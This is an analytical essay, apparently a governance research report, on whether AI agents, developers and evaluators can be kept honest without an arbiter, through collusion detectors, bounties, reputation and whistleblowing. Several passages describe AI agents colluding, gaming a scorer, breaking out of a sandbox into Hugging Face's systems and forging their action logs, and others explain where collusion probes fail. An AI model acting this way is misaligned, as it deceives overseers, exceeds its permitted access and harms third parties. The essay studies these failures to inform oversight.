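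These detectors did very well on a different task, a card game in which ordinary transcript monitors could not tell colluding groups from honest ones. For each of four models, the best detector scored a random colluding group higher than a random honest group at least 99% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

The detectors were less effective when collusion arose without an instruction, and worked only partly. In one such setting, only 2 of 229 collusive episodes explicitly mentioned the coordination, so reading the transcripts would not have made up for the detectors' weakness.

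Mohsin and Rahman suspected that the detectors were recognising the instruction to collude rather than collusion itself. They ran 2,500 committee episodes and added two comparison groups. One group received the same instruction as the colluders but refused, and the other used a private channel to coordinate honestly.

A probe trained with Rose and colleagues' method could not distinguish agents that colluded from those that refused. The researchers also rebuilt AcMAS, another published detector, which flags agents whose internal activity differs from normal. The table gives the share of agents that AcMAS flagged.

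| Type of agent | Flagged as colluding |
|---|---|
| Colluders | 88% |
| Agents that refused to collude | 85% |
| Honest agents coordinating in private | 76% |
| Ordinary honest agents | 19% |

This is a serious problem for mutual monitoring because honest monitors often need to coordinate. Two overseers who compare notes before accusing a developer could look much like the third group. Other members should want to protect an agent that refuses a corrupt offer. If reporting or refusing such an offer triggers an alarm, agents have less reason to do either.

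Mohsin and Rahman trained a better probe by including refusers and honest coordinators in its training examples. It caught 86% of collusion attempts and raised false alarms in 1% of the other episodes. But when they removed the instruction from the text the model was processing, the probe could barely separate colluders from refusers. It ranked a colluder above a refuser 61% of the time, down from almost 100%.

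They then let agents choose whether to collude and trained a probe on those decisions. This probe relied less on the instruction, but it caught only 45% of attempts at the same 1% false-alarm rate, and its worst errors involved agents that were coordinating honestly. If 1% of 10,000 groups were colluding, it would catch 45 of those 100 groups and wrongly flag 99 of the other 9,900, so more than two-thirds of its alarms would be false.

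The researchers also trained a collusive goal into some models without mentioning it in any prompt. One probe flagged every group with the goal, but also 21% to 28% of the comparison groups without it. The probe trained on free choices raised no false alarms but detected only 14% of the groups with the goal. These tests used ten scenarios and a fairly small model, so the exact rates may not hold for stronger systems.

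Mohsin and Rahman tested their probe on collusion that arose unprompted, in recordings from the code-checking game that Cahyono later used. The probe did no better than chance. A simple classifier based on word counts ranked a collusive episode above an honest one 89% of the time, because those agents discussed the arrangement openly. The agents in the other setting almost never mentioned theirs, so neither internal probes nor transcript readers are reliable enough alone.

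A probe of this kind also needs access to the internal activity of every agent it monitors, which only the developer normally has for a closed model. An outside overseer would have to trust the developer to run the probe and report the result. The probe also cannot detect a deal between the developer's staff and a human evaluator.

### Paying agents to report each other

If detectors are unreliable, overseers could instead give colluders a reason to expose each other. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) suggests borrowing from the laws against price-fixing. The truck maker MAN avoided a European fine of about €1.2 billion by revealing a cartel it belonged to. Under a similar rule for AI agents, the first to confess would escape punishment, and those who confessed later would get less relief. Each colluder would then worry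 that another might confess first.

Idowu and colleagues also propose bounties for agents that report others, and dedicated whistleblower agents whose only goal is to find collusion. They identify several difficulties:

- An agent may file false reports to harm a rival.
- Two agents may take turns colluding and confessing in order to collect the rewards.
- A developer can reset or copy an agent, which makes future punishment less of a threat.
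- An agent may have learned a collusive habit without representing it as collusion, and then it has nothing to confess.

Their paper describes these ideas but does not test them on AI agents. Liu and colleagues did test a system of bounties, anonymous reports and deposits. Each agent pays an honesty deposit when it joins. A colluder that reports the others before any damage occurs receives their deposits, so with three colluders and a deposit of 1,000, the first valid report earns 2,000. To report, an agent must pay a second deposit, which it loses if the report is false. Cryptography hides which agent made the report.

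The researchers simulated ten agents that earned 100 for each task, and grouped two to five of them as potential colluders. With no honesty deposit, all the potential colluders colluded. With the models' randomness turned off, a deposit of 1,000 eliminated collusion for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 2,000 eliminated it for DeepSeek V3.2. With high randomness, it took 3,000 to 4,000 to bring collusion close to zero for every model. These deposits are large, since an honest agent earned about 7,000 in the whole simulation.

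Removing anonymity or the bounty made collusion more common. At a deposit of 1,000, DeepSeek's collusion rate rose from 63% to 85% when reports were no longer anonymous. At a deposit of 500, removing the bounty raised ChatGPT-5.4's rate from 53% to 67%. Without a bounty, DeepSeek's rate rose back to 53% when the honesty deposit reached 4,000, so heavier penalties did not reliably make up for the missing reward.

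There is less evidence on false reports. In the simulations that included false accusers, the system's manager upheld the one genuine report and rejected the two false ones. The false accusers ended up with about 6,000, less than an honest agent. Liu and colleagues argue that removing the reporting deposit would greatly increase false reports, but they did not test removing it alone.

More importantly, the system assumes an honest manager that judges the evidence and decides who loses a deposit, which makes the manager an arbiter. An automatic contract can hold the money and pay it out, but somebody still has to decide whether collusion happened. Without a trusted manager, the colluders could try to bribe whoever makes that decision.

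### Why a bounty may not beat a bribe

Even with an honest manager, colluders who can pay each other not to report can undermine a bounty taken from another colluder's deposit. Suppose two agents each gain 100 by colluding, and each has paid a deposit of *D*. An agent that reports receives *D* but gives up its gain of 100. Its partner would lose *D* + 100, so the partner would pay up to that much to prevent the report.

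If a side payment loses nothing in transfer, silence is always worth more than reporting. By staying silent, the potential reporter could keep its 100 and receive nearly *D* + 100 from its partner, while reporting would earn it only the bounty of *D*. Raising the deposit doesn't help, because it raises the bounty and the possible bribe equally.

If 40% of any payment between the agents is lost, silence is worth at most 100 + 0.6(*D* + 100), or 160 + 0.6*D*. Reporting is then better if the deposit, *D*, is more than 400. If only 10% is lost, the deposit must be more than 1,900. So whether the system is cheap or impossible to run depends on how efficiently the agents can pay each other.

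Anonymous reporting could make a bribe less attractive, because the agent that takes the payment might report anyway. But this protection is weak when only the two colluders know about the deal, because the one that didn't report knows that the other did. A developer and an invited evaluator would usually be in that position.

A bounty from an outside fund could exceed the largest possible bribe. But agents could collude just to collect it, and somebody would have to control the fund.

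### Measuring the loss in transfer

None of these experiments measured how much value is lost when an AI bribes a monitor to stay silent. A direct test would give a monitoring model proof that another model had broken a rule it could have followed. If the monitor reported the violation, the other model would lose 10 points. The two models could communicate, and the guilty one could offer the monitor points, useful work, or leniency when their roles were reversed.

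Researchers would then vary the reward for reporting from 0 to 10. They would need a control group in which payments were impossible, to see how many monitors reported without any reward. They would also need to let some pairs keep their memories over many rounds, since memory sustained collusion in the code-checking game. Finally, they would need to repeat the test with human overseers who depended on the AI's work.

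Side deals would be expensive and fairly easy to prevent if rewards of 1 or 2 were enough to make monitors report as often as they did in the control group. If many monitors still accepted bribes at rewards of 8 or 9, side deals would be cheap, and the group would have to pay almost the full value of the hidden evidence to learn about it.

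## Does reputation restrain developers and overseers?

A side deal that nobody can prevent may still leave its parties worse off if it comes to light later, even without an arbiter to punish them. Customers and employees can leave a developer that hid a dangerous fault, and other companies can stop sharing information with it. The public can stop believing an evaluator that passed the faulty model.

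Reputation deters misconduct only if the misconduct becomes known, the people who learn of it can withdraw something the wrongdoer values, and the expected loss outweighs the gain. Suppose a developer gains 2 by hiding a bad test result and has a 20% chance of being found out. The loss from exposure then has to be more than 10 to deter it. If exposure would come ten rounds later and the discount factor is 0.9 per round, the loss has to be more than about 29, because a loss ten rounds away counts for only about 35% as much as one today.

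Withdrawal can also become impossible. *The Two Genie Game* (Lewis-Sandy, 2026) models a community choosing between an AI that seeks its users' approval and one that audits its own actions for harm. When users tell one another about bad experiences, the community can switch to the audited AI. But once that AI dominates, nobody switches back, even if its audit turns out to measure the wrong harms.

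### A small chance of facing somebody committed

Cooperation in the earlier two-party game broke down if both sides knew which round was last. David Kreps, Paul Milgrom, John Roberts and Robert Wilson showed in 1982 that a little doubt about the other side's character can restore most of the cooperation. In one of their models, a player thinks there is a small chance that its opponent always plays tit for tat, cooperating first and then copying the other player's last move. The number of rounds in which either player cheats then has an upper limit that does not depend on the game's length. In a long game, the players cooperate until near the end.

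The reasoning is easier to follow with a slightly different committed type, which monitors until its partner shirks and always shirks after that. As before, both parties score 3 if both monitor and 1 if both shirk, while a lone shirker scores 5 and its partner 0. Each party thinks there is a 5% chance the other is committed.

With 50 rounds left, a party that shirks reveals that it is not committed. It gets at most 5 now and 1 in each of the other 49 rounds, a total of 54. If it instead monitors until its partner shirks, it gets 150 from a committed partner and, in the worst case, 49 from an uncommitted one that shirks at once. Its expected total is then at least 0.05 × 150 + 0.95 × 49 = 54.05, so monitoring is slightly better even in the worst case. The advantage is larger when more rounds remain. In a game of 1,000 rounds, neither party shirks in the first 950, although both are probably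 selfish and both know when the game ends.

So a selfish developer has a reason to behave like a principled one, and the mere possibility that Hurwicz's intervenors exist can do some good. But if a round is a major model release, a company that makes four a year would need more than twelve years to complete 50 rounds. If the chance of commitment is 1% instead of 5%, the parties need 250 rounds. The argument also assumes that everybody sees every lapse. A developer whose lapses stay hidden can keep both its good reputation and the gains from cheating.

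### Users who trust only a strict overseer

Reputation matters most to a developer when its customers act on it. *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues, 2025) describes a game in which users decide whether to adopt an AI system, a developer decides whether to make it safe, and a regulator decides whether to be strict or lenient. The game comes from evolutionary game theory, which studies populations whose members copy more successful strategies.

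In the main version, adoption is worth 4 each to the developer and the regulator, whose budget grows with the industry. Safety lowers the developer's payoff by 0.5. Strictness lowers the regulator's payoff by 0.5, the smaller of the two values tested. A strict regulator that catches an unsafe developer fines it 1.5, which lowers the regulator's own payoff by another 0.5. The table leaves out any bonus for catching offenders. Each cell gives the developer's payoff, then the regulator's.

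| Regulator and developer | Users adopt regardless | Users adopt only if the regulator is strict |
|---|---|---|
| Strict, safe | 3.5, 3.5 | 3.5, 3.5 |
| Strict, unsafe | 2.5, 3 | 2.5, 3 |
| Lenient, safe | 3.5, 4 | −0.5, 0 |
| Lenient, unsafe | 4, 4 | 0, 0 |

If users adopt AI regardless of how strict the regulator is, the regulator does better by being lenient whatever the developer does, and the developer then does better by being unsafe. If users adopt only under a strict regulator, leniency earns the regulator nothing, so it becomes strict and the developer does better by being safe. Balabanova, Bashir and colleagues (2025) report in *Media and responsible AI governance* that their earlier work also found that effective regulation and safe development required users to make their trust depend on how well regulators perform.

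Reputation can fail to restrain developers and regulators in two cases. First, if strict regulation costs 5, the other value Buscemi and colleagues tested, a strict regulator facing a safe developer gets a payoff of −1 and would do better to be lenient and get 0. Second, if users trust nobody at the start, safety and strictness both cost money and earn none, so distrust, unsafe development and lenient regulation can persist.

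A further problem for mutual monitoring is that the regulator in this game is an arbiter, because it can impose fines. Without the fine, an unsafe developer under a strict overseer gets 4 instead of 2.5, more than the 3.5 it would get by being safe. Users who check only whether the overseer is strict will then adopt unsafe systems, so they also have to act on what the overseer finds.

Balabanova and colleagues come close to this case by adding journalists and other commentators, who can investigate either developers or regulators. When commentators investigate developers and users follow their advice, an unsafe developer sells nothing, so its payoff is 0 even without a fine, compared with 3.5 for a safe developer. When commentators investigate only the regulator, the developer's incentive still depends on the fine. In a group without an arbiter, a newspaper that reports on the models themselves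 is therefore more useful than one that reports on how diligent the evaluators are.

Commentators, however, can guess instead of investigating. In the model, their reputation gains when their advice is right and suffers when it is wrong. If both amounts are 2, a wrong guess leaves a commentator 4 worse off than a right one. If guesses are wrong 25% of the time, guessing therefore lowers the average payoff by 0.25 × 4 = 1, and investigating is better only if it lowers the payoff by less than 1. The model fixes how often guesses are wrong. In practice, a commentator who recommends everything will seldom be wrong once nearly all developers are safe, so commentators, like the overseer in the inspection game, will then have little reason to investigate.

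### Trust as checking less often

Users can also check an AI themselves by testing its answers or reading an audit of it. *Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) defines trust as a reduction in this checking. In one of the paper's strategies, the user checks every round until the developer has been safe several times in a row, then checks only occasionally. After a single bad result, the user goes back to checking every round. Over 50 safe rounds, a user who checks the first five and then checks a tenth of the time makes 9.5 checks on average instead of 50.

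An unsafe developer gets one round of business from a user who checks, and all 50 from a user who never does. Suppose again that adoption is worth 4 per round and safety costs 0.5, and that nobody can impose a fine. A safe developer averages 3.5 per round. If a share *x* of users adopt without checking and the rest check, an unsafe developer averages

4*x* + (4/50)(1 − *x*),

which exceeds 3.5 once *x* is above about 87%. So users who never check can safely ride along with those who do, up to a point. The trouble is that when every developer is safe, the users who never check are slightly better off than everyone else, because they save the effort. Others copy them until the share passes 87% and unsafe products become the better business.

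When checking takes less effort, that drift slows, because users save less by skipping it. A penalty larger than the cost of safety removes the incentive to be unsafe, because even a developer whose users never check would lose by it. Bashir and colleagues find three lasting outcomes: users stay away from unsafe systems, adopt unsafe systems widely, or adopt safe ones widely. Safe systems are widely adopted when penalties exceed the cost of safety and checking is easy enough that users keep doing it at least occasionally. A group with no arbiter has the checking but no such penalty, so it lacks one of the conditions for that outcome.

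Buscemi and colleagues also had language models play the regulation game, with three copies of GPT-4o or three of Mistral Large as user, developer and regulator. The prompts described the payoffs, and the players could not talk to each other. For single-round games with unconditional trust, theory mostly predicted trusting users, unsafe developers and lenient regulators. The GPT-4o users mostly refused to trust, and the regulators were stricter than predicted, especially when the bonus for catching offenders was high. Letting users condition their trust on the regulator's reputation made the GPT-4o players more trusting and better behaved, but trust stayed low with Mistral Large. Across all their tests, however, the researchers concluded that conditional trust tended to make developers and regulators behave worse.

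The strategy that works in the theoretical model did not reliably work in the simulation. Both language models date from 2024 and had nothing at stake, so the result is weak evidence about how companies would behave. It is slightly better evidence about whether an AI could stand in for a user or an overseer, because swapping the language model changed the outcome.

### Auditors who depend on the companies they audit

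Reputation can also encourage an overseer to report inaccurately. An auditor has one reputation with the public, which wants accurate reports, and another with its clients, who may want flattering ones. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested how much this matters in a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, published in 2013. The law there required heavily polluting factories to hire an outside auditor every year, and each factory chose and paid its own.

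The researchers worked with the state's pollution regulator and 473 factories, and randomly assigned about half of the factories to a new system. Under this system, the regulator picked the auditor at random and paid a fixed fee from a central pool, and technicians repeated some of the auditor's measurements to check their accuracy. In the second year, auditors also earned more for accuracy.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories broke the limit for particulates, the fine dust in smoke, when the true figure was 59%. Many of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, which suggests that they were making numbers up. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to pass a reading that should have failed. In response, factories cut their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations, and the worst polluters cut the most.

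This experiment is the best evidence available on what happens when the audited party picks and pays the auditor, and it counts against relying on the auditor's reputation alone. Auditors under the old system had a public reputation to lose and misreported anyway. The experiment changed how auditors were chosen, where their pay came from and how their results were checked all at once, so it cannot show which change mattered most. All of these changes also relied on a regulator, which served as a kind of arbiter. AI evaluations are also harder to recheck than chimney emissions, which would tend to make the problem worse.

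### What outsiders learned about the Hugging Face break-in

The events of 2026 test whether developers' misconduct becomes known. OpenAI gave this sequence in its technical report of 26 August.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 26 May | By this date agents had reached the internet through a flaw in the server that supplied their software. Around then an internal team noticed forbidden internet access and agents leaving one another messages |
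| 27 June | A security alert led staff to a test of hacking skills called ExploitGym. The on-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, staff found that agents had taken administrator-level control of the server. They took it offline, made repairs and resumed the tests two days later |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face's production systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced that somebody had attacked it |
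| 20 July | OpenAI connected the attack with its own agents and told Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI told the public |

Fear of a bad reputation cannot make a company disclose a problem that its decision-makers haven't understood. OpenAI went public within a day of making the connection, but Hugging Face had already announced the attack, and eight weeks had passed since OpenAI's staff first noticed agents doing things they shouldn't. OpenAI conceded that some of the early signals could have prompted an earlier response, and said that the leaders responsible for handling incidents had not grasped the significance of the messages in early July.

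The outside investigators, the nonprofits METR and Redwood Research, published their findings on the same day. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents had used an unauthorised message board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI had unintentionally given many of the agents tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed, and they were looking for a way to fool the program that would score them. They went into Hugging Face mainly for clues about how that program worked.

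The agents believed that the scorer would read the record of their actions and fail them for cheating, though OpenAI had not switched on any such check. Some developed a way to make the record show one command while they ran another, and the investigators found this in at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts. Those cases were small, obvious trials, and the investigators could not rule out subtler ones. Such tampering directly threatens reputation as a restraint, because outsiders can punish only what they can see in the record.

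The report by the outsiders OpenAI invited was far more revealing than OpenAI's own about the agents' reasoning and organisation, but the warnings of May and June come from OpenAI's report. The outsiders could not have supplied most of them, because OpenAI had limited their inquiry to the period from 26 June to 13 July. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, thought that the outside report was far more revealing and that OpenAI's mostly confirmed what people already knew. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) puts OpenAI's report at 37 pages and the outsiders' at 91.

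The terms also ruled out questions about how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how the behaviour arose in training, and whether the planned repairs were adequate. Agents took over parts of OpenAI's own infrastructure after 13 July, and the terms excluded that too. Buck Shlegeris, Redwood's chief executive, says in The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* that this later episode is probably more important for judging how severe the incident was and whether OpenAI is fixing it.

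OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the outside report, apart from a description of the terms. METR stated that, except where the report notes otherwise, no redaction affected anything important to its conclusions. METR took no fee, but it used about $400,000 worth of free computing on OpenAI's models. The investigators wrote in a footnote that METR depends on good working relationships with companies, and that they knew a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in future. These considerations affected judgment calls during drafting and redaction, though METR stands by its conclusions.

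A commenter on the version posted to the forum LessWrong, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, argued that nobody should call such a report independent, because OpenAI could edit it and refuse access next time. That goes too far if it means the findings are worthless, since the report contains much that embarrasses OpenAI, and METR's openness about the pressure lets readers take it into account. Still, METR is a conscientious evaluator and says that concern for future access shaped how it wrote, which a less conscientious evaluator would not have disclosed.

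### Who imposed the consequences?

Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026), a law firm's digest, says that Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI all confirmed in September that AI agents had escaped their test environments. It also says that Australia's prime minister revealed on 23 September that an OpenAI agent had got into the country's Medicare statistics portal in June. According to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), the Australian government called the disclosure of that incident inadequate. On 10 November the government announced that it would legislate for compulsory incident reports and independent evaluations, with a new regulator and significant penalties.

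Exposure did have consequences, but the heaviest came from governments. California sued and Australia promised a law. A developer that wants to stay unregulated has a reason to avoid bad publicity, because it can lead to an arbiter where none existed. This restraint differs from the one in the evolutionary models, in which users punish an unsafe developer by leaving.

Publicity can also hurt the more honest company, because a developer that reports its accidents looks more dangerous than one that hides them. Suppose that disclosing an incident loses a company 4 units of trust, and that outsiders have a 20% chance of discovering an incident it conceals. Concealment then loses less trust on average unless being caught would lose the company more than 20 units. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has called for a culture of transparent accident reporting, and the Australian review recommends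 exploring legal protection for those who report incidents and near misses. Both measures would reduce the harm a company suffers from disclosing an incident, but they would do little to raise the chance that outsiders discover a concealed one.

### The Accord and the planned standards body

On 29 September 2026, six AI companies and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes as voluntary. Business Standard's *US AI accord* explains its four layers:

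1. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, and keeps them from breaking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks whether those controls work and sees that the company fixes any faults.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from the internal team and the outside auditor, and makes sure that problems get fixed.

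This chain of monitors ends inside the company. The Accord names no common auditor and no single testing method, so a signatory can meet the third layer with an evaluator of its own choosing. The Accord does add a public promise to appoint an auditor. A journalist can discover that a company has broken this promise by appointing no one, but a company that appoints a timid auditor has kept it.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have a more ambitious plan, a Standards Authority for Frontier AI. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported in September that they hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027, without government oversight. They had wanted federal oversight first, according to Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*. According to 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, the body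 would support outside tests before release, write rules for reporting incidents, specify how companies should carry out their existing voluntary promises, and accredit auditors. The planners had not decided whether it would run tests itself, and they did not expect it to cover Meta or many developers of open models at first.

The idea came from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates American stockbrokers. CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body* quotes him as expecting most of the money to come from industry, which also pays for FINRA. But American law requires most brokers to belong to FINRA, FINRA can fine or expel them, and a federal agency supervises it. An AI body without those features could publish a finding that a member had broken the rules, but it couldn't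 stop the member from resigning.

A body that assigned auditors to developers could improve on the present arrangement, because a developer that cannot choose its auditor cannot drop a strict one. Removing that choice was part of the reform that improved auditing in Gujarat. Accreditation alone would help less, because developers could choose the most lenient accredited auditor.

Critics worry more that the body would help its founders collude. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, has accused the leading American labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for a narrow exemption from antitrust law so that companies could coordinate on safety, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission said he was deeply suspicious of such requests. Kandori and Matsushima's theorem, which is about collusion between firms, gives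 this objection some support.

Other pledges may have no consequences for developers who break them. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* describes the "Paris call" of November, in which ten AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, agreed to allow some independent testing and give early warnings of danger. Google and Meta had not signed, and BetaKit notes that nobody yet knows how the agreement would be enforced.

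### Should developers choose their evaluators?

*Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, by the legal research institute LawAI, argues against relying on reputation to restrain developers and overseers. It concerns proposals for governments to license private organisations to certify AI developers. A bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would require the largest developers to retain such a certifier, and Connecticut has enacted a pilot in which certification would help a company in court. Developers would typically select and pay their certifier, which gives the certifier a financial reason to go easy on them.

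Whether an evaluator does better by being soft on a developer depends on how likely the softness is to be exposed. Suppose the evaluator expects future work with the developer to be worth 10, and an honest but harsh report makes another invitation 30 percentage points less likely. The evaluator then loses 3 on average by being harsh. If it writes a soft report and the softness is exposed, it loses 20 in public credibility. With a 10% chance of exposure, the average loss from being soft is only 2, so the evaluator does better by being soft. With a 20% chance, the loss is 4, and it does better by being honest. If evaluators are assigned from a pool, a harsh report no longer reduces their future work, so they do better by being honest at any chance of exposure. An evaluator that charges no fee, such as METR, faces the same trade-off if it needs access from the developer.

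Supporters of private certification argue that certifiers understand the technology better than a government agency would, and that competition between them keeps standards current. But if developers choose their own certifiers, certifiers will compete to please developers. The government that licenses certifiers would then have to identify the lax ones and withdraw their licences, and in doing so it would be acting as an arbiter.

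OpenAI defends its conduct on more practical grounds. It says that it invited the METR and Redwood researchers in, supported publishing their findings, set an important precedent for the industry, and will use the experience to better support future investigations. The researchers confirm part of this, reporting that OpenAI asked them back twice after they pointed out gaps in their data and eventually gave them over a thousand unredacted transcripts. No law required OpenAI to let anyone in, and without its invitation there would probably have been no outside report. Companies also have legitimate secrets. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, replies that outsiders inspect nuclear and aircraft systems, whose makers also have secrets to protect.

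The practical defence explains well why evaluators accept these terms, but it does not show that the terms are good. It also weakens once developers have agreed to outside scrutiny in general, because they could then let somebody else choose the evaluator. After the break-in, METR itself called for independent researchers to lead or closely review inquiries into serious incidents, with access to training data and the models involved, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Amodei has proposed outside evaluators with permanent access. Permanent access would help a good deal if the developer could not revoke it after an unwelcome report.

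LawAI would instead make developers buy liability insurance, so that whoever assesses the risk loses money by getting it wrong. If careful inspections cut the annual chance of a $100 million payout from 3% to 1%, they save the insurer an average of $2 million a year, so it will pay up to that much for them. But the insurer owes nothing unless someone can trace the harm to the developer and, if necessary, convince a court. A large enough disaster would also bankrupt the insurer before it paid in full. Insurance therefore suits frequent, visible accidents better than hidden or catastrophic ones.

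### What record would show that reputation works?

Companies that expect to benefit from a reputation for honesty should report their own failures before others find them, and companies that hide failures should end up worse off. Both predictions can be tested with a few years of incident data.

| What to record | If reputation restrains developers and overseers | If it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Who revealed each serious incident first | Usually the developer | Usually a victim, a leaker or a government |
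| Time from the first internal warning to disclosure | Days, and falling | Months, or until exposure is unavoidable |
| What customers, staff and partners do afterwards | They leave companies that concealed an incident more than those that reported one | They stay, or punish both alike |
| Which evaluators developers invite back | Harsh ones as often as mild ones | Mostly mild ones |

Early evidence from 2026 on the first two rows is discouraging. Hugging Face announced a break-in to its systems before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible, and the Australian public learned of the June intrusion from their prime minister in September. But two cases prove little, and both come from one company that has since published a lot about its failures. A broader study could start with METR's *Frontier Risk Report* of May 2026, which documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers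 had acted against their users' intentions. A researcher could check how many of them the developer had already made public.

Any such count leaves out incidents that nobody has revealed. Suhas Subramanyam, a member of Congress sponsoring the FRONTIER Act, said he believed the Hugging Face attack was unprecedented but could not know, because reporting is voluntary. Outside evaluators could estimate the number of undisclosed incidents by comparing a random sample of each developer's internal logs with what the company had disclosed. The developer would have to let the evaluators choose the sample.

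## Will insiders report, and will their reports count?

When a company doesn't disclose an incident, someone who works there usually knows about it. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) describes a letter by twenty House Democrats that drew on The New York Times. According to the letter, two OpenAI employees warned executives months before the Hugging Face break-in that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models in tests. The executives replied that testing had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. Nobody acted on the warning, and other employees may not report problems at all because they fear for their jobs.

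### Why acting on every report exposes the reporter

*Corruption, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2014) models the fear of retaliation with three players. A principal wants to stop misconduct but can't see it, an agent may misbehave, and a monitor sees what the agent does and can report it to the principal but can't prove it. In an AI company, these might be the board, an executive who could skip a promised safety test, and a researcher on the executive's team.

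The board moves first and announces how often it will investigate after a report and how often without one. The executive then decides whether to skip the test, and privately tells the researcher what he will do to her if an investigation starts. Finally, she decides whether to report. He sees whether the board investigates, but not whether she reported.

If the board investigates every report and nothing else, an investigation proves that the insider talked. The person she would report can threaten to ruin her career if one starts, so she keeps quiet, no investigation starts, and he never has to carry out the threat. Promising anonymity helps little when only one or two people could have known, and Chassang and Padró i Miquel cite studies in which anonymous channels did not make people more willing to report.

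Now suppose the board investigates after 70% of reports and 30% of silences. A report then raises the chance of retaliation by 40 percentage points instead of 100. If she values having spoken at 4 units, whatever happens next, the threat needed to cancel that rises from 4 units to 10. The executive also has to punish her in 30% of cases even if she stays silent, because he can't tell whether she reported.

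In the paper's numerical example, the monitor (the researcher) benefits only if somebody investigates. She gains 4 from an investigation that she prompted and 1 from one that started without her. The executive gains 5 by skipping the test, loses 10 if an investigation finds him guilty, and loses 20 for each unit of harm he does to the researcher, perhaps because of legal risk. The table shows what he does under five policies.

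| Board investigates after a report / after silence | Threat that silences her | His average loss if she reports | His average loss if he silences her | What he does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% / 0% | 4.0 | 10 | 0 | Skips the test and threatens her |
| 100% / 5% | 4.2 | 10 | 4.7 | Skips the test and threatens her |
| 100% / 11% | 4.4 | 10 | 10.7 | Runs the test |
| 70% / 30% | 6.3 | 7 | 40.5 | Runs the test |
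| 52% / 6% | 4.4 | 5.2 | 5.9 | Runs the test |

He skips the test whenever the smaller of his two losses is below 5. He runs it in the last three rows, so every investigation that takes place there is needless. Protecting her leads to 11, 30 or 6 of these investigations per 100 projects.

The higher the ratio between the two rates, the more strongly the board's action suggests that the researcher reported. In the last row, the board ignores almost half of the reports it receives, which lets it investigate fewer silences while keeping that ratio low. The cheapest policy in this example is to act on 50% of reports and about 5% of silences.

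Needless investigations can also weaken the incentive to be honest. Suppose the board acts on 60% of reports, so an executive who skips the test and gets reported gains 5 but loses 6 on average, leaving him 1 worse off. If an honest executive loses 4 when investigated, then investigating 10% of the cases where the monitor reports nothing leaves him 0.4 worse off on average, and honesty is still better. At 30% he is 1.2 worse off, and he does better by skipping the test. Monitors with a grudge are another danger, because they can lie under the same protection as honest reporters.

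A board would need to convince people that its choices were random. Chassang and Padró i Miquel suggest scrambling the answers before the principal (here, the board) reads them. Survey software could change a random share of "no concern" answers to "concern", and a researcher suspected of reporting could then point out that the software might have produced the "concern" answer.

### Who would investigate?

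The principal in this model can commit to a policy in advance and ensure that an investigation hurts the guilty. A group without an arbiter may have nobody who can do both.

The board comes closest, since it can order staff to open their files. But boards learn most of what they know from executives, and reports often don't reach the board. The two employees who warned OpenAI's executives were complaining to people who wanted to release the models. When the people who should act on a report are also the people it is about, they can ignore it and have no need to threaten the reporter.

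Rivals would want to hear about a competitor's lapses, but they would be too eager to be reliable, and an employee who told them would probably be leaking trade secrets. Journalists can investigate a company and seriously damage it if it is guilty. But they seldom investigate without a tip, so a story about a company's internal affairs strongly suggests that somebody talked. Journalists are therefore close to the first row of the table.

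The public can't investigate a company, but public anger can drive away its staff and customers. Wiblin, in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, argues that objections from staff, investigative journalism and public pressure have achieved a remarkable amount for the effort put in. He thinks one reason is that companies fear their employees will decide they are working for the bad guys. Losing staff and customers punishes a company without an arbiter, but only after somebody has spoken up.

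Even an arbiter may depend on insiders. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed against OpenAI, accuses the company of answering subpoenas with little more than public material and redacted messages. It also quotes a public warning by current and former employees about losing control of AI. These are allegations, but a state that cannot get a company's records needs the people who have seen them even more.

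### Who exposes corporate fraud, and what it costs them

Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales published the best-known field evidence in 2010. They studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004 to find out who had brought each one to light. Employees exposed 17% of them, auditors 10%, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal agency responsible for policing such fraud, 7%.

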